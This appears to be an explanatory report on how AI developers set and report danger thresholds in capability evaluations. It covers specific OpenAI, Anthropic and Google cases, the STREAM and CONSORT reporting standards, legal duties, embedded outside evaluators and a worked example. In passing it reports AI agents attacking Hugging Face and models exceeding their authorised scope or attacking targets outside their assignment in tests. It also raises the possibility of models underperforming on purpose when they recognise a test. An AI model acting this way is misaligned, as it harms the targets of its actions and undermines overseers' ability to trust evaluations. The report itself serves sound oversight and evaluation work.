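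Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither of its risk thresholds for AI research. It used five tests from a set called RE-Bench and left out two because they needed internet access, which it considered a security concern. The omission is reasonable, but it means the conclusion covers five kinds of task rather than seven, which anyone comparing the score with another developer's needs to know.

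### Results that changed OpenAI's decisions

In the cases so far, the developers found that a model was below a danger threshold. OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

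OpenAI had published the standard well beforehand, in its April 2025 framework. The framework requires safeguards during development, and in August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters. Outsiders could therefore compare what OpenAI did with what it had said it would do. But OpenAI defined the level in prose, so they could not work out in advance which test result would trigger it, or tell afterwards whether an earlier model should have triggered it.

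It is also hard to know how much the capability tests contributed. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. By then it had learned that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A real attack is a strong reason for caution whatever the test scores are, so OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls even without a formal threshold.

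In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. None of the three risks in OpenAI's framework (weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement) directly covers this problem, and OpenAI has no known public threshold for how reliably a model must stay within scope.

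Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so the tests clearly had some influence on the company's decisions. A missing threshold matters less when a developer errs on the side of caution, but it will matter for the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), about seven weeks after the news about its predecessor. Unless OpenAI publishes the standard it applied in September, readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or an easier one.

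Anthropic also changed a conclusion because of real incidents. In July it rated the risk that Opus 5 would cause catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions as "very low". By September it rated this risk one step higher, as "low", for its newest models. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it learned how some models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. No test score had passed a threshold, so a conclusion based only on scores would not have reflected these incidents. This is a fair argument for leaving developers some room for judgement.

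### What critics found missing

Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly failed to support their claims of safety. His main complaint was that the companies seldom explained why their results, which were often high, meant that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its o3 model was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Of the four tests OpenAI reported, o3 scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed the model below its High level without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

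OpenAI could have had a good explanation, since experts can do well on a written test and still fail at lab work. The later trial with laboratory novices found this gap between models' written scores and their practical help. But a developer that has this argument should make it and state what result would prove it wrong. Otherwise, it could use the same argument to excuse any score up to 100%. OpenAI was later more cautious with GPT-5, released a few months after o3. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists GPT-5 as a model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry.

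Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic dropped a caveat from one report to the next. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology questions had become too easy to serve as a valid rule-out test. In its next report, on the Claude 4 models, it gave results on these questions and stated that the models were below its threshold, without repeating the warning. A reader who started with the newer report would not have known that Anthropic had considered the test too easy a few months earlier.

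His other complaint was that developers underestimate their models by testing them badly. Google first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then at about 0.72 after recalculating to allow for several attempts. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% with a better set-up. He accepted that Meta's model was not dangerous, but Meta had reached that conclusion by a method that would also have cleared a dangerous model. He described his examples as cherry-picked, because too little was public for a systematic study, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

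A third complaint concerns which version of a model developers tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely gave results both with and without safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a model answers 70% of dangerous questions correctly without safeguards and 5% with them. A reader who sees only the 5% may think that the model lacks the knowledge, but someone who gets round the safeguards would get correct answers to 70% of the questions.

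A reader who sees only the 70% can't tell whether the safeguards work. Both figures matter for deciding on a release. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but refuses reliably with them, Bowen and colleagues think it may be safe to offer as an online service, where the developer keeps control. Publishing the model itself would not be safe, because users could then remove the safeguards.

According to the review, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, even though customers could easily remove them at the time by retraining the model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without explaining how often it still refused, and gave no results with safeguards. Meta summarised its weapons tests in one sentence, without saying which version it had tested. OpenAI did best, with detailed results for both versions of its o1 model. The review is part of a position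 paper and covers only a few companies' reports on models from around 2024, so "rarely" is a fair summary of those reports but not a measured rate.

More recent reports give readers some of what Bowen and colleagues wanted. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, and disclosed in the executive summary that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. TNW reported that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers would also need the figure with the classifiers switched on to judge how safe the released model is.

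The companies that publish the most are the most exposed to these criticisms, because critics have nothing to recalculate when a developer publishes only a sentence. The Future of Life Institute found no safety-framework classification for the biological tests of xAI's Grok 4 or Meta's Llama 4. Greenblatt similarly wrote that Anthropic was probably still evaluating capabilities better than other companies were.

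### Overrides that a reader can check

A developer is sometimes right to override a threshold. In McCaslin and colleagues' example above, a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test is evidence that a model lacks expert skill. Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, and the evaluators then find that 20 of the questions it got right had appeared online with their answers. Without those 20, its score is 45 out of 80, or 56%. That is below the threshold, but with so few questions the 95% interval still extends to 67%. If the evaluators write 100 new questions and the model gets 45 right, the interval ends at about 55%, and they can fairly rule out expert skill.

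They would be justified because they found a specific fault in the test, replaced it with better evidence and published both scores. If they had written only that "experts judged the overall picture reassuring", they might have been just as correct, but readers could not have told. Readers can also ask whether the developer would have mentioned the fault if the score had been low. Evaluators who look for leaked questions only after a bad result will make their models look safer than they are, even if every leak they find is real.

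The table compares the main cases by what a reader could have known. "Danger threshold" in the fourth column means the level the developer was trying to rule out.

| Model and risk | Standard set beforehand | Result | Conclusion | Reason for any gap | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, AI research | Rule-out scores on benchmark tasks | "Roughly reached" | Below danger threshold | Short tasks don't amount to a job; no surveyed employee thought the model could do one | Model report, pp. 12–13; tests from p. 134, survey from p. 142 |
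| Claude Opus 5.5, AI research | Doubled pace of progress | No sustained doubling due to AI | Below danger threshold | No gap | Model report, executive summary |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, AI research | Doubled pace of progress | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Below danger threshold | The model's remaining limitations | Model report, section 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cybersecurity | Alert and danger thresholds, scores not given | Alert threshold crossed | Below danger threshold | Google sets the alert lower on purpose | Model report, pp. 14–17; technical report, pp. 30–32 |
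| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Critical level, defined in prose | Critical level reached | Critical | No gap | OpenAI's *Path to Astra* |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, staying within its authorised scope | None known | Not reliable | Release shelved | No threshold to compare | Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal* |

Opus 4.5 comes closest to a justified override, though strictly, reaching the threshold only removed an easy way to clear the model. Anthropic admitted that the model had reached the rule-out scores and gave a sound reason why this proved little. The replacement evidence was weak because readers had to trust the opinions of 18 employees. Readers could at least look for the thresholds in earlier reports, such as the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which covered the same two sets of research tasks.

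The Mythos 5.2 conclusion is less convincing than the August one but easier to check. Anthropic published the estimate, its interval and the number of refits that reached 2, and a commentator used them to argue that the company was wrong. The public version from August stated a firm conclusion without disclosing that Anthropic thought the opposite plausible, so readers had no basis for disputing it until METR described the private version. August was the worse piece of reporting, even though its conclusion may well have been closer to the truth because the acceleration was at an earlier stage then.

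## Reporting rules that keep thresholds in view

Readers could check some of the overrides in the previous section because the developer had published the threshold, the score and its reason for setting the score aside. Reporting rules are meant to make publishing those details routine. STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills, is one detailed attempt and includes the earlier example of a 60% rule-out threshold.

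### STREAM's criteria on thresholds

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Scores that would rule a capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions the model answered |
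| Elicitation | 3 | Safeguards that were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | Margin of error and number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

Under STREAM, a report earns 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 for failing it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The points show how far a report falls short of this "all must pass" rule. The rule is needed because a report could earn over 90% of the available points while missing both of the criteria that matter most for thresholds.

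One of these two criteria concerns individual tests. For half a point, the report must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For a full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them briefly, and state whether the evaluators set them before or after running the test.

The other criterion concerns the overall conclusion. For half a point, the report must state what results or other evidence could have significantly changed that conclusion. For a full point, it must also state whether the evaluators had pre-registered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible outsider. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a verdict rule, though the standard doesn't use that term. A developer tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance that a model's risk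 rating will go up if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help.

Both criteria reward disclosure, whatever the developer discloses. McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing score ranges before seeing the scores, but a developer that admits choosing them afterwards can still earn the full point, because the criterion requires it only to state when it chose them.

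STREAM grades how well developers report their evaluations. A developer could run badly designed tests, draw the wrong conclusion and still earn full marks if its report gave readers enough detail to notice these problems. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological skills, so it leaves out trials with human participants and the AI research thresholds that Anthropic has had so much difficulty with.

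### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard came out. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any single test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so a typical report would probably have done worse.

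All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. They reduced the risk of error by having two people grade most tests independently, and they invited the companies to object before the grades were final.

None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how it would combine the results, which left it in the same position as the managers of the reading programme. OpenAI's framework mentions "indicative thresholds" that the company sets in advance, but the reviewers wanted OpenAI to share them more publicly.

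Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When the reviewers added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Developers often argue that a model isn't dangerous because it does worse than experts, and readers of this report couldn't tell that the argument no longer worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

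### What CONSORT 2025 adds

CONSORT, the guideline that COMPare used to check medical trials, now has 30 items, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains each one. Authors must give the trial's registration number and date, and say where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. They must also report a result, with a margin of error, for every primary and secondary outcome, and label each additional analysis as planned or post hoc.

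They must also define each outcome in four parts: what they measured, which value they analysed, how they combined participants' results, and when they measured it. The reading programme's "could read a set text aloud" might become "number of mistakes, on the final test, as the share of pupils making five or fewer, at the end of the school year". That definition would stop the managers switching to ten mistakes later.

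Authors who declare a change to an outcome must also say why and when they made it, because a change is more suspect if the researchers already know which group is doing better. In a good example from Hopewell and colleagues, a trial's safety board noticed during a masked analysis that fewer patients were dying than expected, which meant the trial would be too small to give a clear answer on deaths alone. The researchers added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems, and explained why in their report.

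Authors often don't follow this rule. Hopewell and colleagues cite two studies that compared trial protocols with publications. Primary outcomes differed between the two in 62% of 102 trials in one study and 40% of 48 trials in the other. None of the 150 published reports mentioned a change.

Some researchers also misunderstand the deadline for setting outcomes. One trial team defended itself to COMPare by saying it had listed all its outcomes before unblinding the data. But as Goldacre and colleagues pointed out, CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial started. An AI developer could make the same mistake by claiming that it had fixed a threshold "before the final results" when its staff had been watching preliminary scores for weeks.

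Unlike STREAM, CONSORT also sets rules for the abstract. The abstract must name the primary outcome and give its result for each group, with the size of the effect and its margin of error. A model report could therefore satisfy all of STREAM and still have a misleading first page.

Like STREAM, CONSORT is not a measure of quality, as Hopewell and colleagues stress. Its effect also depends on enforcement. Hopewell and colleagues report that trials are better reported in journals that endorse CONSORT, but most of the trials that COMPare checked in endorsing journals had broken it.

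### Legal duties

Neither STREAM nor CONSORT is law. In the United States, the main binding rules on AI thresholds come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their danger thresholds, and to follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

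When developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A developer could still comply with the law if it set a very lenient threshold, or if it relaxed a strict one and published its reasons within 30 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties to publish and follow a safety framework.

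The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding but voluntary. Developers that sign it promise to define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do. They also promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models before release. Independent external evaluators must also assess each of these models under the code, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The public may see only a summary of the report, and in some cases may see nothing.

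The code is meant to help developers follow the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company that doesn't sign the code must still assess and reduce serious risks from its most advanced models, and show the regulator how it does so.

### The September pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed an accord at the White House that included independent evaluation. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see.

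Anthropic has done the most to carry out its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company, with company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the architecture of the models.

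On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that give each group the access its assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that this access falls short of what employees have. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI has kept its September promise.

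The right to publish is at least as important as access. The table compares the two new arrangements with an OpenAI pilot that ended a month before the pledges. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
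| People | One from each group | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they can publish | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Their own findings, with no company veto | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Whether they can discuss the redactions | No | Yes, and they can call them excessive | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

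The newer terms are clearly better for readers, who can at least learn that something is missing. One of Apollo's terms is more restrictive and bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Staff also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

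Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have METR's freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the highest so far. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, but those in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, cannot. SecureBio has published reports on its pre-release tests independently of developers, and says it plans to keep doing so when transparency requires it.

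Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another unsettled question. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

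Embedded evaluators can examine a company's reasoning, but both companies' leaders still decide whether a model has reached a threshold. A modest next step would be to give the evaluators a dated copy of the thresholds and the verdict rule before each round of tests.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice do laboratory work that might lead to a biological weapon. The dates and figures here are invented. On 2 March, a week before testing starts, the developer gives an outside evaluator a short plan:

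- The release version of the model will take six tests of 400 questions each, once, with web search on and safeguards off.
- The danger threshold for each test is the average score of human experts who took the same test.
- A test counts as "reached" if the model's score is at or above the threshold, and as "clear" if the whole 95% interval is below it. Anything else is "unresolved".
- If any test is reached, the model needs stronger safeguards before release. If none is reached but at least one is unresolved, the developer must write new questions and test again. If all six are clear, the standard safeguards are enough.
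- Staff may add precautions at any time. If they change the tests or the analysis, they must log the date, the reason and which results they had already seen, and publish the results both with and without the change where possible.

The developer chose an "any" rule because each test covers a different obstacle that often stops novices, and it accepts that this will cause more false alarms. The evaluator keeps the plan private during testing but publishes its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Editing even one character of the plan would change the hash, so anyone who later sees the plan can confirm that it is the original.

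The scores arrive on 17 March.

| Test | Danger threshold | Score | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning experiments | 70% | 52% | 47% to 57% | Clear |
| Finding published methods | 80% | 71% | 67% to 75% | Clear |
| Troubleshooting failed laboratory work | 60% | 66% | 61% to 71% | Reached |
| Interpreting laboratory images | 65% | 41% | 36% to 46% | Clear |
| Analysing sequence data | 75% | 64% | 59% to 69% | Clear |
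| Completing long tasks with software | 50% | 38% | 33% to 43% | Clear |

The log has two entries.

| Date | Change | Results staff had seen | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Removed 12 image questions because the files would not open | None | Image test has 388 questions |
| 19 March | Found 30 troubleshooting questions online with their answers, and removed them | All | Score falls from 66% to 64%; threshold still reached |

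Staff looked for leaked troubleshooting questions because they disliked the result on that test, so they also checked the other five tests for leaks and found none. The model had answered 27 of the 30 leaked questions correctly. Without them, it got 237 out of 370 right, or 64%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 69%. The lower end of the interval is now below the threshold, but the model still passes because the plan counts any score of 60% or more as reaching it.

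The report's summary opens with the result that decided the verdict:

> The model scored 66% on laboratory troubleshooting, above our danger threshold of 60%, and scored below the other five danger thresholds. So under the rule we set on 2 March, we will release it only with stronger safeguards.

The developer prints the full table and the log immediately after the summary. It also reports that two of the seven people on its safety team thought the leak had made the troubleshooting test unreliable and wanted to replace it before reaching a verdict. The decision, dated 27 March, is to release the model once the stronger safeguards are working. The developer may write a new troubleshooting test, but it must submit the test and its threshold to the evaluator before using it to overturn the verdict.

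The developer copies the names, thresholds and order of the tests from the plan into the report. *Writing up your clinical trial report for a scientific journal* recommends copying and pasting outcomes to keep a report consistent with its protocol. This makes unnoticed changes of wording less likely and deliberate ones easier to spot.

### A misleading summary of the same results

A less scrupulous developer could have opened with this:

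> The model averaged 55% across six biosecurity tests, well below the average danger threshold of 67%. It stayed below the threshold on five of the six, and our experts found no significant increase in risk.

Both averages are correct, and so is the count of five out of six. The table shows which rule exposes each claim.

| Claim | What it hides | Rule that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The average was well below the threshold | The plan does not use averages | Verdict rule in the dated plan |
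| Five of six tests were below the threshold | The sixth decided the verdict | CONSORT's rule that an abstract must give the main result |
| Experts found no significant increase in risk | The result that should have changed their conclusion | STREAM's criterion on what would have changed the conclusion |

If the developer had instead raised the troubleshooting threshold to 75% on 18 March, every test would have looked clear. A reader of the report could not have known about the change, but the evaluator could have found it in a minute by comparing the report with the plan. In California, the misleading summary might also be illegal, though the developer could argue that it wrote it in good faith.

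### Objections and replies

A developer could have written a lenient threshold of 75% into the plan on 2 March and followed every rule afterwards. Requiring a human baseline makes this harder, because the developer would have to explain why a model could beat experts by up to 15 percentage points without causing concern. STREAM also requires details of how many experts took the test, how qualified they were and how much time they had, so readers can judge whether the baseline is sound.

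Publishing the thresholds before testing would help more, because if only one evaluator sees the plan, no one else can challenge it in time. Neither STREAM nor SB 53 sets a minimum standard for the thresholds themselves, so this objection is only partly answered.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise a more basic objection to rule-out thresholds in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A test can show that a model has a capability, but a low score might mean only that the evaluators failed to draw it out. On some cybersecurity tests, for example, a better set-up raised the score from 5% to 100%. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that alert thresholds will always give a warning, because a dangerous capability might appear at the same time as its supposed early signs.

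Tests could in principle rule out misuse if evaluators are better than the likely attackers at getting a model to help. Evaluators are more likely to outperform amateurs than governments, so a developer should state which attackers it has ruled out. If it specifies "a novice with web access and a month to spare", others can test the claim. Specifying the attacker doesn't help if a model deliberately underperforms because it recognises that it is being tested, and no threshold based on scores alone can solve that problem.

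Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". An earlier example is LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By that September, an OpenAI model had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

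A plan can allow for this by stating when a test expires. For example, it could set a rule that once a model scores above 90%, the test can no longer clear that model or its successors. Saturation would then lead to more caution or a new test, and the developer could not use it as a reason to ignore the result. A saturated test can still help clear a weaker model, since a low score on an easy test is good evidence that the model lacks the skill.

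A threshold set for one test rarely suits the test that replaces it. In its report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it introduced harder tests of disallowed content because its earlier ones had become relatively saturated. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A developer that replaces a test should therefore set a new threshold and run both tests on at least one model, so that readers can see how the old and new scores relate.

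A test's format can matter as much as its questions. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. When the test's creators used a harder format that required finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Even a fresh test gives only a rough measure. "No single benchmark result should be read as a precise measure of AI capability," researchers at the UK AI Security Institute say in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This imprecision is a reason to use several tests and to label scores close to a threshold "unresolved". Dropping thresholds would not solve the problem, because judgements based on the same tests would be just as imprecise.

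Publishing test questions or methods for bypassing safeguards could help the people the tests are meant to guard against, but publishing a figure such as 60% tells them very little. Under STREAM, developers can withhold sensitive details without losing points if they share them with an independent body and include that body's statement about them in the report. They can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts redacted.

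The greater risk is that a company will call something hazardous because it is embarrassing. METR's terms with Anthropic reduce this risk by limiting redactions to categories fixed in advance and letting METR complain publicly. The earlier pilot at OpenAI had no such protection.

Evaluators learn things during testing that no plan could have predicted, and a rigid rule might force them to ignore what they learn. Medical researchers handle this problem with adaptive trials, in which they plan in advance how they may change the trial in response to early results, for example by adding patients. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement* separates these planned changes from unplanned ones. Authors must explain any unplanned changes and say whether they had already seen key information when they made them. An AI developer could similarly plan to double the number of questions whenever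 a score falls within five points of a threshold.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* suggests a softer version, in which developers publish an "indicative" set of results that would signal a higher level of risk but are free to reinterpret it later. A company would find this much easier to accept but also much easier to ignore, though it would at least have to explain itself in public.

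The worked example falls between the two. Staff can always be stricter than the plan, as OpenAI was when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without a published threshold, but they need new evidence and a log entry to be more lenient. Staff could still be too strict for poor reasons, but in safety testing that is usually less harmful than being too lenient.

### Types of evidence for each safeguard

Few of these safeguards have been tested directly. In the table, "experimental" means that researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions. "Comparative" means that they compared groups that already differed, or compared the same kind of report before and after a change.

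| Safeguard | Type of support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed thresholds and analysis fixed in advance | Comparative | Less p-hacking in economics trials with a complete plan |
| Dated outside record with little detail | Comparative, and discouraging | No clear reduction in p-hacking in economics from registration alone |
| Verdict rule | Argument alone | Arithmetic shows that different rules give opposite answers |
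| Deciding result in the opening sentence | Experimental, but indirect | Experiments on readers of medical abstracts and news |
| Reporting checklist | Comparative for CONSORT, argument alone for STREAM | Better reporting in journals that endorse CONSORT |
| Log of deviations | Argument alone | Undeclared changes are common in trials |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Argument alone, with a few cases | Evaluators' own accounts of what access let them find |
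| Legal duties to disclose | Argument alone | Laws too recent to have been studied |

The experiments on readers only indirectly support putting the main result first, because they compared texts with and without spin rather than summaries with the result in different places. According to a review of ten studies cited by Hopewell and colleagues, trial abstracts improved after CONSORT issued guidance on them, though other changes in those years could have contributed.

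The most direct claim about embedded evaluators comes from METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which says that deeper access let METR put a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That is plausible, but METR was describing the value of its own work to its supporters. A fairer test would have two teams assess the same model, one with an outsider's access and one with an employee's, and compare the conclusions each reached before seeing the other's.
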